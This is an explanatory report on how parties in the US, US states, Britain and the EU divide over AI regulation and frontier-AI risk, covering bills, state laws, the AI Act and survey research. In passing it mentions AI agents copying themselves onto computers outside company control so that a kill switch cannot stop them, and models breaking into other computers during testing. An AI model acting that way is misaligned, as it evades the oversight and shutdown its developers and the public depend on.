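Pre-empting state laws divides people who agree about the danger. Cruz insists that a federal standard must deal with what he calls the "patchwork" of state laws, and developers want relief from those laws in return for accepting federal rules. Cantwell won't give up state laws for a weak standard. Some senior Republicans thought the Obernolte-Trahan draft overrode too few state laws, while safety groups thought it overrode too many. The writer Anton Leicht argued that giving up state laws for federal rules was worth it because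 the government urgently needs to build its capacity to oversee AI. Trahan's December essay praises California's and New York's frontier laws, but her bill as introduced would probably have suspended them for three years.

Party competition was also an obstacle. In June, House Democrats signalled that they would oppose the draft, partly because they did not want to give Republicans a success before the midterms. By September, Jeffries was citing Trahan's work as an example of what his party was doing on AI. Republicans may now be just as reluctant to give Democrats a success before 2028.

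The bills also assign the work to different departments. Hawley and Blumenthal chose Energy, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories. Lieu and Moran chose Homeland Security, and Trahan and Warner chose Commerce. Trahan wants oversight in public instead of "buried inside the national security apparatus". The choice of department affects which committees can claim a bill, and their chairs have little reason to give up a subject that attracts so much attention.

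AI companies lobby for rules as well as against them. Amodei and Thune discussed Thune's bill on a call. In June, OpenAI proposed compulsory federal evaluations, but said the evaluators should have no power to approve or block a release. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill has roughly the same limit, while Trahan's revision goes further. Members also know how much the industry's super PACs can spend. But Cruz and Johnson favoured light regulation before any of this, so lobbying may have strengthened their position without creating it.

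Many members don't know which rule would work. Paul said it would be "crazy" to regulate an entire industry in one day without hearing from the people in it. Tillis wanted companies to design their own standards before Congress turned some of them into law. Cruz objected that Warner's bill gave the board too much authority, and preferred a role for "independent judges". Even a kill switch, the simplest idea, wouldn't stop an agent that has copied itself onto computers the company doesn't control.

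A bill that gets past these obstacles will still need Republican votes in the Senate, at least four if Democrats hold 56 seats. Thune, Hawley, Kennedy and Cramer will still be in the Senate, and all four have distanced themselves from Trump's view of the risk. However, Thune wants testing to be optional, while Hawley wants it to be compulsory. To override a veto, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and two-thirds of the House.

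Before the election, Trump promised to become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). Thune thinks Trump is "not really dug in" on AI and is mostly reacting to the noise around it. Thune had spoken to Trump privately, but he also had a bill he wanted Trump to sign.

Democrats could avoid a direct fight by attaching AI rules to a bill that Congress must pass every year, as both parties did with chip exports. Ed Mills, an analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, told Reuters that a crisis might build enough support to overcome Trump's opposition, and that a law was much more likely than people expect. But members might disagree widely about what counts as a crisis. After failures at Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration and CNN in November, campaigners called for kill switches, while the administration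 said its investigation had found no link between the incidents.

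## Do red and blue states regulate AI differently?

State legislators passed more than a hundred AI laws in the first half of 2026. Republican-run (red) and Democratic-run (blue) states are passing similar laws on chatbots, deepfakes and data centers. They differ most over discrimination and the safety of frontier AI, and so far only blue states have passed broad laws on either.

### What turns a state bill into a party fight

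Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff tried to explain why state legislators agreed about AI at first and what later divided them in *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026). They emailed 7,355 legislators in December 2021, and 129 offices in 44 states took part, a response rate of about 2%. None were in California or Texas.

Of those who answered, 65% wanted to start regulating AI immediately, with no significant difference between the parties. Similar shares of Democrats (76%) and Republicans (70%) called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern. But 67% of Democrats preferred formal regulation to looser oversight, compared with 38% of Republicans.

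The sample contained only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so chance could produce a gap of up to 18 points. The 29-point gap on formal regulation is larger than that, but the survey could easily have missed a real 10-point difference in how much the parties worry. The legislators who chose to answer questions about AI also may not be typical.

The researchers also studied the hearings and votes behind four state laws from 2019 to 2022, and identified four triggers of partisanship, including how supporters define the problem. In Idaho, Republican Greg Chaney sponsored a bill on software that helps judges decide whom to release before trial. The bill originally required proof that the software was free of bias, and some colleagues denied that racial bias was a problem. Chaney dropped the requirement and argued that the public should be able to see how the software works. The Republican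 legislature passed the bill unanimously.

The choice of policy tool can also divide the parties. In 2019, both parties in Illinois supported requiring employers to tell applicants and get their consent before using AI to assess video interviews. Two years later, some Republicans voted against a bill requiring employers who rely on such software to report applicants' race, even though it included no penalties.

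Another trigger is who joins the debate. When Colorado considered a bill on discrimination in insurance pricing in 2021, ten insurance associations opposed it or asked for big changes, and twelve civil-rights and consumer groups supported it. The bill passed on a party-line vote. A year later, six academics testified for a Colorado bill restricting facial recognition, and only two security-industry witnesses testified against it. Some Republicans who had opposed the insurance bill voted for this one.

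The policy field in which legislators place a bill also matters, because they bring that field's old arguments to the debate. The facial-recognition bill covered schools as well as the police, so it was partly an education bill and avoided some of the usual fight over policing. Jacobson and her co-authors call this "subsystem shopping", which means looking for the policy field where a proposal will meet the least resistance.

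Four laws can't show which trigger matters most, since the two Colorado bills differed in subject, witnesses and whom they regulated. In Idaho, a trade group for bail insurers helped draft the bill, because its members lose business when software leads courts to release more defendants. Republicans may have been responding to that industry as much as to the argument for transparency. Jacobson and colleagues also warn of a "pseudo-consensus", in which Democrats accept a weak rule as a first step and Republicans accept it to prevent a stronger one.

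Voting records suggest that the early agreement was already fading. *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024) examined more than 1,700 votes by individual legislators on 32 roll calls between 2019 and 2022. Democrats were more likely to support consumer protection, but party made no clear difference on bills to develop the AI industry. AI votes were at first less partisan than votes on other subjects, but by 2022 they were more partisan.

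The partisan gap over AI regulation narrowed among local officials after ChatGPT came out. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 524 officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023. Support for regulating AI rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats, so the gap fell from 32 points to 16. Officials from the two parties also expected similar harms. But favouring regulation in a survey is easier than voting for a particular law, and most of these officials didn't expect to make decisions about AI soon.

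### Laws by subject

In *Patchwork or Consensus?*, a memo for the Institute for Family Studies, Hayden (2026) classified 276 AI-related laws that states enacted from 2023 to 2025. Only 33 (12%) imposed specific duties on companies that develop or use AI. The institute opposes broad pre-emption, so it has a reason to play down the burden of state laws. But MultiState, a firm that tracks legislation, also found few such duties. In *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025*, it counted private-sector mandates in 28 of the 144 AI laws enacted in 2025.

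The table combines Hayden's counts with a tally for the first half of 2026 from *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026). A law can belong to more than one category.

| Subject | Laws | Typical requirement | Which states act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes | 82 in 38 states, 2023–2025 | No sexual fakes of real people; labels on faked political advertisements | Red and blue |
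| Companion chatbots and child safety | 14 in early 2026 | Warn users that the chatbot isn't human; respond safely to talk of self-harm | Eight red, six blue |
| Government use | 85 in 34 states, 2023–2025 | Study or list the systems agencies use; keep people in charge of some decisions | Red and blue |
| Discrimination and other high-stakes decisions | 24 in 13 states, 2023–2025 | Assess or disclose software used in hiring, insurance or health care | Broad laws in blue states, narrow ones in both |
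| Frontier-model safety | One each in California, New York and Illinois | Publish safety plans; report serious incidents | Blue |
| Data centers | 28 in early 2026 | Pay for the power they need; disclose energy or water use | Red and blue |
| "Right to compute" | Montana passed the first in 2025 | Government needs a compelling reason to restrict lawful computing | Red |

Republican chatbot bills are more likely than Democratic ones to include strict age checks and parental oversight. Montana's law limits government restrictions on computing, but it also requires a risk-management policy for infrastructure that AI controls.

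Party control is a weak predictor of whether a state passes any AI law. By July 1, 2026, 61% of the states where Republicans held the governorship and both chambers (roughly 14 of 23) had passed one that year, compared with 69% of those where Democrats did (roughly 11 of 16). If one fewer Democratic state had acted, the shares would have been almost equal.

The convergence was a surprise because Babwah Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues had found in *State Technology Policy Report 2025* "deepening partisanship" in technology laws, and expected the divide to grow. Babwah Brennen suggests that Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws may have contributed, because it exempted child safety and data centers. That gave legislators in both parties safe subjects to work on, though voters' concerns would probably have led them to these subjects anyway. The order could also explain why the number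 of states passing AI laws by July fell from 39 in 2025 to 29 in 2026, but some legislatures don't meet in even-numbered years.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, hire an outside auditor and be able to shut a model down. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. Elon Musk and Geoffrey Hinton supported the bill, while OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Newsom objected that it covered only the largest models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

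A year after vetoing SB 1047, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, another bill by Democratic senator Scott Wiener. It requires large frontier developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. Unlike SB 1047, it doesn't require them to hire an auditor or build in a way to shut down their models. Anthropic endorsed the bill. The governor, the ruling party and the local industry were the same in both years, so the lighter requirements are the most likely reason Newsom signed this one. After his veto, he had also appointed a group of experts, whose report recommended more transparency.

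New York's RAISE Act was stricter when legislators passed it in June 2025. That version barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which Hayden describes as 100 serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, signed the act that December after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California.

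The Senate had passed the bill 58 to 1 and the Assembly 119 to 22. Democrats held 41 Senate seats and 103 Assembly seats, so at least 17 of the 22 Republican senators and 16 of the 47 Republican Assembly members must have voted for it. A frontier-safety bill can therefore win many Republican votes, at least in a state where Republicans can't block it.

Illinois added yearly independent audits in a law that Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026 (ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law*, 2026). The audits start in 2028. OpenAI had opposed similar bills but endorsed this one. The company spoke of "reverse federalism", in which a handful of big states write rules that AI developers everywhere end up following (Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026*).

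Pritzker blamed Congress and the president for not passing a similar law, saying many of them were "captive to special interests", as Dougherty (2026) reported in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*. Such laws also have some support outside the left. The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

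### Colorado, Texas, Utah and Florida

Colorado's 2024 AI Act, written by Democrats, would have required developers and users of high-stakes software to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Companies that used the software would also have had to assess its effects and notify the people it affected. Consumer groups supported the bill, and much of the technology industry opposed it. Jared Polis, the Democratic governor, signed it but then asked legislators to rework it. The Democratic-led legislature first delayed it until June 2026 and then cut it back sharply. State legislators across the country introduced dozens of broad bills against AI discrimination in 2025, and all of them failed.

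In Texas, Republican Giovanni Capriglione first proposed a bill that Langehennig (2025), in *The Politics of AI Innovation in the US States*, described as building on Colorado's law. The version Governor Greg Abbott signed in June 2025 is much narrower. It prohibits developing or using AI with the intent to encourage self-harm or crime, discriminate unlawfully or produce sexual images of children. The House passed it 146 to 3 and the Senate 31 to 0.

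Intent makes a large practical difference. If a hiring program rejects more women than men without anyone intending it, the unequal result alone doesn't break the Texas law. Colorado's original act would have required the companies involved to take reasonable care to prevent it.

Utah, also Republican, requires businesses in some situations to tell customers that they are dealing with AI. Owners of mental-health chatbots must disclose that the chatbots are machines, and they can't sell users' identifiable data. Republican legislator Doug Fiefia tried to also require safety plans from developers, but his attempt ended when the White House objected.

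Florida Republicans disagreed over whether the state should regulate AI. In December 2025, Governor Ron DeSantis proposed parental controls on chatbots and limits on data centers. The state Senate supported much of his chatbot plan, but the House, which Republicans also control, did not take it up in the 2026 regular session. House leaders preferred to leave AI to the federal government.

Governors of both parties, including Newsom and Virginia Republican Glenn Youngkin, have stopped ambitious AI bills. Youngkin vetoed a bill on AI discrimination in 2025. Marc Levy of the Associated Press found that legislators then proposed more targeted bills.

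### Abbott and the data centers

Greg Abbott changed his position on data centers twice in six months. In 2015 he signed a law that exempted large projects from sales tax for 20 years, and in November 2025 he called Texas the "epicenter of AI development" (Mesa 2026, *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win*). Then rural Texans began to complain about the strain on power and water while Abbott was running for re-election.

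In June 2026 Texas Governor Greg Abbott said the state must end the tax break. In August he paused new connections to the electricity grid while officials audited the projects. On September 21 he told the state's environmental regulator to issue no permits for data centers until the audits were complete (Cobler, 2026, *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*). But campaigners found 35 permitting actions in the weeks after the order (Baddour, 2026, *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds*).

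Abbott's Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called the moratorium "a scam" and predicted he would lift it right after the election. She beat him on November 3. Ten days later, his office told the regulator that the grid operator had finished gathering information, and by November 16 permitting had resumed. One of the first permits went to a gas-fired power plant for a SpaceX data center.

Abbott had always tied the freeze to the audits, and the operator had received answers from 93% of the projects. But the operator did not plan to publish its findings until December 10, so the permits resumed before the public could see them. This supports Hinojosa's view that Abbott was mainly trying to get through the election.

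Hinojosa takes office on January 19 and wants a new moratorium until the legislature passes protections. She may get Republican help, since 23 of the 31 state senators, including the Republican finance committee chair, support repealing the tax exemption. Democratic governors have changed course too. Leubsdorf lists Newsom, Pritzker and Pennsylvania's Josh Shapiro among possible presidential candidates who acted to slow data centers in their states.

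### Party, industry or subject?

The subject of a bill best explains whether the parties fight over it. Democrats controlled Colorado during both of its votes, which were a year apart, but only the insurance bill split legislators cleanly by party. In Texas, Abbott changed his policy on data centers while remaining a Republican.

Party control matters more for frontier safety. All three laws come from the 16 states that Democrats fully control. Three states picked at random from the 39 under one-party control would all be Democratic only about 6% of the time. But Langehennig points out that California and New York also have some of the most professional legislatures, with more staff and longer sessions, which makes complicated bills easier to write. Democrats control most of the ten legislatures she ranked as most professional, so legislative capacity may explain some of what looks like the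 effect of ideology.

Local industry seems to affect what a law says more than whether a state passes one. AI companies helped defeat SB 1047 but did not keep California from regulating them, and Illinois, which has no leading lab, passed the toughest audit rule. Industries that AI threatens can push Republicans towards regulation, as the bail insurers did in Idaho. Tennessee, a Republican state with a large music business, voted unanimously in 2024 to protect people's voices from AI copies.

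White House pressure also makes it hard to tell what Republican states would do without it. Fiefia's bill resembled the blue states' frontier laws. If Utah passes a version of it, it will no longer look as if only Democratic-controlled states can pass such laws.

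## How do parties in Britain and the European Union divide over AI risk?

In the United States, only Democratic-run states have passed broad laws on frontier AI. In Britain, a Conservative prime minister made the dangers of frontier AI a national cause, and Labour has not yet passed the law it promised on the subject. In the European Union, most of the left, the center and the center-right voted together for the AI Act, which binds frontier developers as well as companies that use AI to hire staff or approve loans.

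### Sunak and Bletchley

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government began with a plan for light regulation. In March 2023 it proposed that existing regulators, such as those for medicines and finance, should apply five principles to AI, including safety and fairness. It did not want a separate AI regulator.

Sunak began to focus on catastrophic risk from AI that spring. He met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in May, and in June he said he wanted Britain to be the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation. The role suited a country that had left the European Union and wanted influence. Britain had DeepMind, which Google owns, and strong universities, but few companies that trained frontier models. Testing those models would therefore mostly affect American firms.

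Rishi Sunak also presented the danger as a matter of national security. In an October 2023 speech he warned that terrorists could use AI to build chemical or biological weapons, and that in extreme and unlikely cases humanity could lose control of AI completely. He also said in the speech that Britain would not "rush to regulate". A Conservative who disliked new rules for business could still support government scientists testing models for weapons risks.

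In November 2023, Sunak hosted governments and AI companies at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Sunak also launched the AI Safety Institute to test advanced models. Several companies agreed to cooperate, though British law did not require them to.

Sunak's institute was less tied to disputes over race and employment than Joe Biden's order, and Labour kept it. Speaking to senior MPs on November 30, 2026, Andy Burnham, the current Labour prime minister, gave Sunak credit for setting it up, according to the transcript in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

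### Labour's promise

In opposition, Labour agreed with Sunak's Conservatives that frontier AI could be dangerous, but it wanted to go further and pass a law. Its leader, Keir Starmer, said in 2023 that he would create an AI regulator with a robust set of rules, according to the University of York. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". According to Osborne Clarke's *What will the next UK government do about regulating and supporting AI?*, the Conservatives proposed no new AI legislation.

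Labour won the election that July and did not introduce the bill. In January 2025 it published an action plan to increase Britain's computing power, build data centers faster and use AI more in public services. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, presented it to MPs as part of the government's plan for growth and good jobs (Kyle, *Artificial Intelligence Opportunities Action Plan*).

A month later, Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and other crime, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. Donald Trump's officials made a similar change to the American institute about four months later. Both institutes continued to work on catastrophic misuse.

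The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers were delaying the bill partly to stay close to the Trump administration. Trump's objection was a serious obstacle, since a British law on frontier AI would mainly bind American companies. In November 2025, a minister told the House of Lords that he could not confirm when any bill would come, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025). When peers asked about AI legislation again in July 2026, the government pointed to a "regulation for growth" bill.

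Kanishka Narayan, who later became the minister for AI, described the government's approach to MPs in May 2026 as "robust regulation at the point of use", according to Westminster Brief. For example, a hospital that uses an AI system must satisfy the health regulator. This is a reasonable way to handle a faulty diagnosis, but it does little about a model that breaks into other computers while its developer is still testing it.

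Starmer remained optimistic in a June speech, praising AI's effect on Britain and urging technology companies to do more to keep people safe (Moore, 2026, *Keir Starmer says the UK is “on the precipice of something truly extraordinary”*).

### Burnham's warning

Burnham replaced Starmer that summer and talked about the danger much more than Starmer had. In September he told the United Nations that Britain could be an "honest broker" for a single set of global standards on frontier AI. A few hours earlier, Trump had told the same meeting that he would resist attempts to rein in the technology, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*.

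On November 30, Burnham published a letter in which the AI Security Institute warned that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". The institute added that it was highly uncertain about this. Burnham told MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined.

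He proposed four principles for an international agreement, which he wants to call the Manchester Compact and complete while Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists them roughly as follows:

- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
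- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- Developers build AI for purposes such as science and medicine, and keep it away from people who would misuse it.

Burnham will also chair a new cabinet committee on AI, and his government has budgeted another £500 million for testing frontier models and for cyber defence. But he has only asked companies to be open and to accept independent testing. Neither the British government nor the US federal government has made frontier developers test their models, though Burnham calls the danger a tipping point and Trump calls it a hoax.

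Narayan defended the lack of a law in a September letter to a parliamentary committee (Narayan, 2026), saying that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". At Labour's conference soon afterwards, he said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He said Britain had in effect banned superintelligence already, because it lacked the power and data centers to build it and because copyright law made training a frontier language model illegal.

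The copyright argument is weak. John Buyers of the law firm CMS said Narayan was "overstating the position" (Breese, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, 2026). A developer who copies books without a licence risks a lawsuit from the copyright owners, but this is not a ban on training. Neither of Narayan's points would protect Britain from a superintelligence that an American or Chinese company built abroad. Narayan seems to recognise the wider danger, since he told MPs on October 12 that Britain could not rely solely on AI companies to manage the risks, and announced a specialist team to respond to major incidents (Narayan, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026).

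### The opposition parties

Conservatives disagree with each other about AI. Lord Harper, who served in Sunak's cabinet, still supports the approach of March 2023 and opposes a single AI regulator, according to the record of the June 2026 debate on Parallel Parliament (2026). Lord Holmes, another Conservative, opened that debate by asking about the case for a cross-sector AI bill. In January, a third Conservative peer, Lord Fairfax, told the Lords that superintelligence was "the most pressing issue facing humanity". He based his question on a warning about AI systems that escape human control from the head of MI5, the domestic security service. National security concerns can evidently still draw Conservatives to the subject, as they did Sunak.

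In 2024 the Liberal Democrats promised a "clear, workable and well-resourced" framework covering AI across the economy, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. In November 2026 their MP Victoria Collins asked the government whether its G20 plans would cover attacks on AI models and attacks that use them. The Greens wanted a precautionary approach to regulation and, according to The Loop's *If you care about AI, this is who you should vote for*, were concerned about AI's effects on working life.

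Reform UK, Nigel Farage's right-wing populist party, did not explicitly mention AI in its 2024 manifesto, according to the Civil Service College's *Special Election Webinar*. Reform led most national polls in 2025, so any position it takes on AI could matter a great deal. The 2024 manifestos are a poor guide to what these parties would do now, because they came out before the warnings and break-ins of 2026.

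### The campaign against superintelligence

On September 8, 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban developing, deploying or operating artificial superintelligence in Britain. He used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets an MP outside the government argue briefly for a new law. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support the bill and seek an international agreement.

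The signatories came from Labour, the Conservatives, the Liberal Democrats and the Scottish National Party, among others, and 15 of them were former ministers. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, names John McDonnell, from Labour's left, and the Conservative Zac Goldsmith. The letter, published by the campaign group ControlAI, shows that the concern has spread across parties. But about one in twenty members of the two Houses signed it, so it doesn't show that most of Parliament wants a ban. The government said the bill was not the right approach, and such bills rarely become law without the government's help.

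Ben Lake of the Welsh nationalist party Plaid Cymru also wants restrictions on superintelligence and binding rules for the most powerful systems. He made these demands before a Commons debate in October (Mansfield, *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*, 2026) and again before one on November 19 (Davies, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, 2026).

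Parliamentary committees have asked for more than the government has offered, though not for a ban. The joint committee on human rights has called for new statutory oversight (The News International, *UK Parliament urges comprehensive AI bill to tackle human rights threats*, 2026). In November the Commons business committee, which has seven Labour members, two Conservatives and two Liberal Democrats, identified ten gaps in British policy. For example, officials have no legal right of access to models and no power to stop a dangerous one, and companies have no general duty to report AI incidents (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *Guardrails for growth*, 2026).

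British politicians may have found it easier to cooperate because no party leader has made denying the danger of AI a test of loyalty, and because the companies they would regulate are mostly foreign. The main disagreement is between ministers, who would have to deal with the cost of a law and the US government's reaction to it, and backbenchers from every large party except Reform.

In Britain, people with right-wing views were more likely to think that the benefits of AI outweighed their concerns, according to a survey by the social research centre NatCen. But City AM's *Labour voters lead AI adoption as public remains split on impact* reported that Labour voters lead in using AI, whereas in the United States very conservative people use it more than very liberal ones. Morgan McSweeney, Starmer's former chief of staff, told a conference in June 2026 that AI was "not about the left and the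 right" but about democracies keeping up with authoritarian states.

NatCen found that political views were most strongly linked to attitudes toward particular uses of AI, especially facial recognition by the police. People with authoritarian views were more comfortable with it than people with libertarian views. Police use of facial recognition also caused the longest dispute between parties over the European Union's AI Act.

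### The fight over facial recognition

The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts laws. The European Parliament and the national governments then amend them and must agree on one text. Members of the Parliament sit in groups made up of like-minded parties from different countries. The largest is the center-right European People's Party (EPP), followed in 2021 by the Social Democrats and the liberal group Renew.

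The Commission's draft of April 2021 treated AI much like other products that can hurt people. It would ban a few uses, set strict requirements for "high-risk" ones such as screening job applicants, and leave most of the rest alone. It would also bar police from using live facial recognition in public places, except to find missing children, prevent terrorist attacks or look for people suspected of serious crimes.

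Social Democrats, Greens, the Left group and most liberals thought these exceptions would let the police watch everyone. A camera has to scan every passenger's face to find one suspect in a railway station. In October 2021 the Parliament passed a non-binding resolution against such mass surveillance by 377 votes to 248, over the EPP's opposition.

The groups in the European Parliament divided over police powers but agreed on most of the Act. In June 2023 the EPP tried to add exceptions to the ban on live recognition in public places to the Parliament's version, and lost. The Parliament then adopted its full position, including a complete ban, by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions.

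The national governments, whatever party led them, sided with the EPP because they run the police. In the final negotiations that December, the governments won back most of the exceptions. The police may use live recognition to search for missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent an imminent attack, or to find suspects in serious cases. They normally need approval from a judge or an independent authority first. The dispute did not concern catastrophic AI risk, since people who oppose facial recognition usually fear how the police will use a system that works.

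### General-purpose models and the 2024 vote

The Parliament's version of the Act also imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models. In November 2023, with negotiations nearly over, the French, German and Italian governments objected. In a joint paper, they proposed that the law regulate uses of AI instead, and that these developers follow codes of conduct and publish basic facts about their models, with no penalties at first.

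National industry explains the three governments' alliance much better than ideology does. President Emmanuel Macron of France is a centrist, Chancellor Olaf Scholz of Germany led a coalition of Social Democrats, Greens and liberals, and Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni of Italy comes from the hard right. But France had Mistral and Germany had Aleph Alpha, young companies that hoped to compete with OpenAI. Cédric O, a former digital minister under Macron, advised Mistral and campaigned against strict rules.

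The Parliament's negotiators refused to leave the largest models to self-regulation, and the governments gave way on the main point. Under the final Act, every developer of a general-purpose model must document how it works and have a policy for respecting copyright. The law presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, the same threshold as for the pause in the Sanders-Casar bill. The developer of such a model must test it for dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act's preamble mentions weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control.

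The European Parliament passed the AI Act on March 13, 2024, by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. The EPP, the Social Democrats, Renew and the Greens had about 490 seats between them, so even if all their members voted yes, more than 30 yes votes came from the Left, the harder right or members without a group. Some supporters may have voted for the law because of its rules on hiring or policing rather than out of fear of catastrophe. But the law also set binding rules for frontier AI, which the US Congress has never done.

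### The delay of 2025 and 2026

The agreement weakened once companies had to prepare for the high-risk rules. Technical standards for complying with the rules were late, and dozens of European companies asked for a pause in July 2025. American pressure had also grown. In February 2025, for example, JD Vance criticised European regulation in a speech in Paris. The same day, the Commission published plans to drop a separate bill on liability for harm from AI. Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat who was steering that bill through the Parliament, objected, although his own party group was calling for less regulation.

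In November 2025 the Commission proposed to delay and simplify the AI Act in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Most high-risk rules were due to apply on August 2, 2026, but the Commission wanted to wait until the standards were ready, with final deadlines in December 2027 and August 2028. The proposal would also end companies' duty to make sure their staff understood AI. The EPP and the groups to its right welcomed the lighter burden. Social Democrats and Greens accused the Commission of giving in to technology companies and to Washington.

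Yet many critics accepted a delay. On March 26, 2026, the Parliament backed its own version by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. Renew and all the groups to its right held roughly 455 seats, and about 30 members belonged to no group, so at least 80 of the votes in favour must have come from Social Democrats, Greens or the Left. Supporters of the Act had a reason to postpone it, because companies can't easily follow rules without standards. In return, they also won a ban on apps that make fake nude pictures of real people.

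The Parliament's negotiators and the governments reached a deal on May 7, which needed a final vote from both before the August deadline. It replaced the Commission's flexible timetable with fixed dates:

| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Date in the May 2026 deal |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for developers of general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
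| High-risk AI inside products such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

The deal kept the frontier rules in force and postponed the rules on discrimination and everyday safety. Trump's officials did something similar with Biden's programme, except that European developers still have legal duties.

### Speeches in 33 parliaments

Parliamentary speeches can show how party families talk about AI in general, which votes on one law can't. Chueri and Törnberg collected 1,514,950 speeches made in 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. Seventeen of the parliaments are in EU countries, and the others include the British Parliament and the US Congress.

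The researchers found 19,411 speeches by searching for words connected with AI and automation. They then used a language model to pick out the 5,317 that linked the technology to work, such as jobs, wages or monitoring by managers. The model also recorded whether each speaker saw AI as a threat or an opportunity and what the speaker wanted done. The researchers did not give the model the speaker's party family. In a check of 538 speeches, the model and a person agreed 98% of the time on which were relevant.

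Of the responses that speakers proposed, 55.2% were about investing in AI and helping people adopt it, 21.8% were about regulating or restricting it, and 20.6% were about training. Only 2.3% were about compensating people who lose out, for instance through unemployment benefits or shorter hours, although earlier research on automation had suggested that compensation would be central to the debate.

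| Party family | What AI means for work | Most common response |
|---|---|---|
| Radical left | A threat in about nine speeches out of ten | Regulate or restrict |
| Greens | More often a threat | Evenly split between regulation and adoption |
| Social democrats | A threat and an opportunity about equally often | Encourage adoption |
| Liberals, Christian democrats and conservatives | An opportunity in at least 80% of speeches | Encourage adoption |
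| Radical right | An opportunity about as often as for conservatives | Encourage adoption |

The percentages cover speeches that took a clear view, and a speaker could mention both a threat and an opportunity.

The study measures talk about AI and work, not catastrophic risk. Lord Fairfax's speech on superintelligence would not count, because it was about loss of control and because the study covers only the lower house of two-chamber parliaments. The largest share of proposals for regulation, 36%, concerned copyright and the protection of artists and the media. A party can be unworried about jobs and still fear extinction, so the table doesn't show who would support tests for frontier models.

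The radical right's enthusiasm for AI is the biggest contrast with the United States, where populists such as Steve Bannon warn that AI will destroy office jobs. Earlier studies found that workers at risk from automation are more likely to vote for radical-right parties, which gave those parties a reason to attack AI. Instead, they mostly talked about national strength and the danger of falling behind. Chueri and Törnberg think these themes fit the parties' usual message better than workplace rules, which the parties tend to leave to the left. American populists may differ because their quarrel with technology companies began over censorship and child safety, before AI threatened many jobs. The European parties could still change their position if job losses become visible.

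Governing parties were also more likely than opposition parties to call AI an opportunity and to favour investment, even after the researchers allowed for party family, country and year. Ministers have to deliver growth and run public services, while their opponents can point to the drawbacks. The study compares different parties rather than following each one over time, so it can't prove that entering government changes a party's views. Labour's move from promising a regulator to promoting growth fits the pattern, but Burnham's warnings, which came after the period the study covers, do not.

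## Would partisan division hurt or help efforts to reduce AI risk?

British MPs from most parties have asked for limits on superintelligence without making it a partisan issue. The United States moved closer to a partisan split in September 2026. Four days after Trump called the danger a hoax, potential Democratic presidential candidates were racing to respond, according to Associated Press' *Potential Democratic candidates race to respond to AI threat amid Trump's dismissals* (2026). People who want safeguards disagree about whether a partisan split will help them.

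### How voters learn which side is theirs

In 1964 a larger share of Republicans than Democrats in Congress voted for the Civil Rights Act. But Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for president that year, voted against it, and his Democratic opponent, Lyndon Johnson, signed it. Edward Carmines and James Stimson argued in *Issue Evolution* (1989) that party leaders split over race first and voters gradually learned where each party stood. Saunders accepts that race started the change but gives more weight to voters' own choices. If Carmines and Stimson are right, party leaders will determine how voters see AI risk, but if Saunders is right, what voters already think about technology and regulation will matter more.

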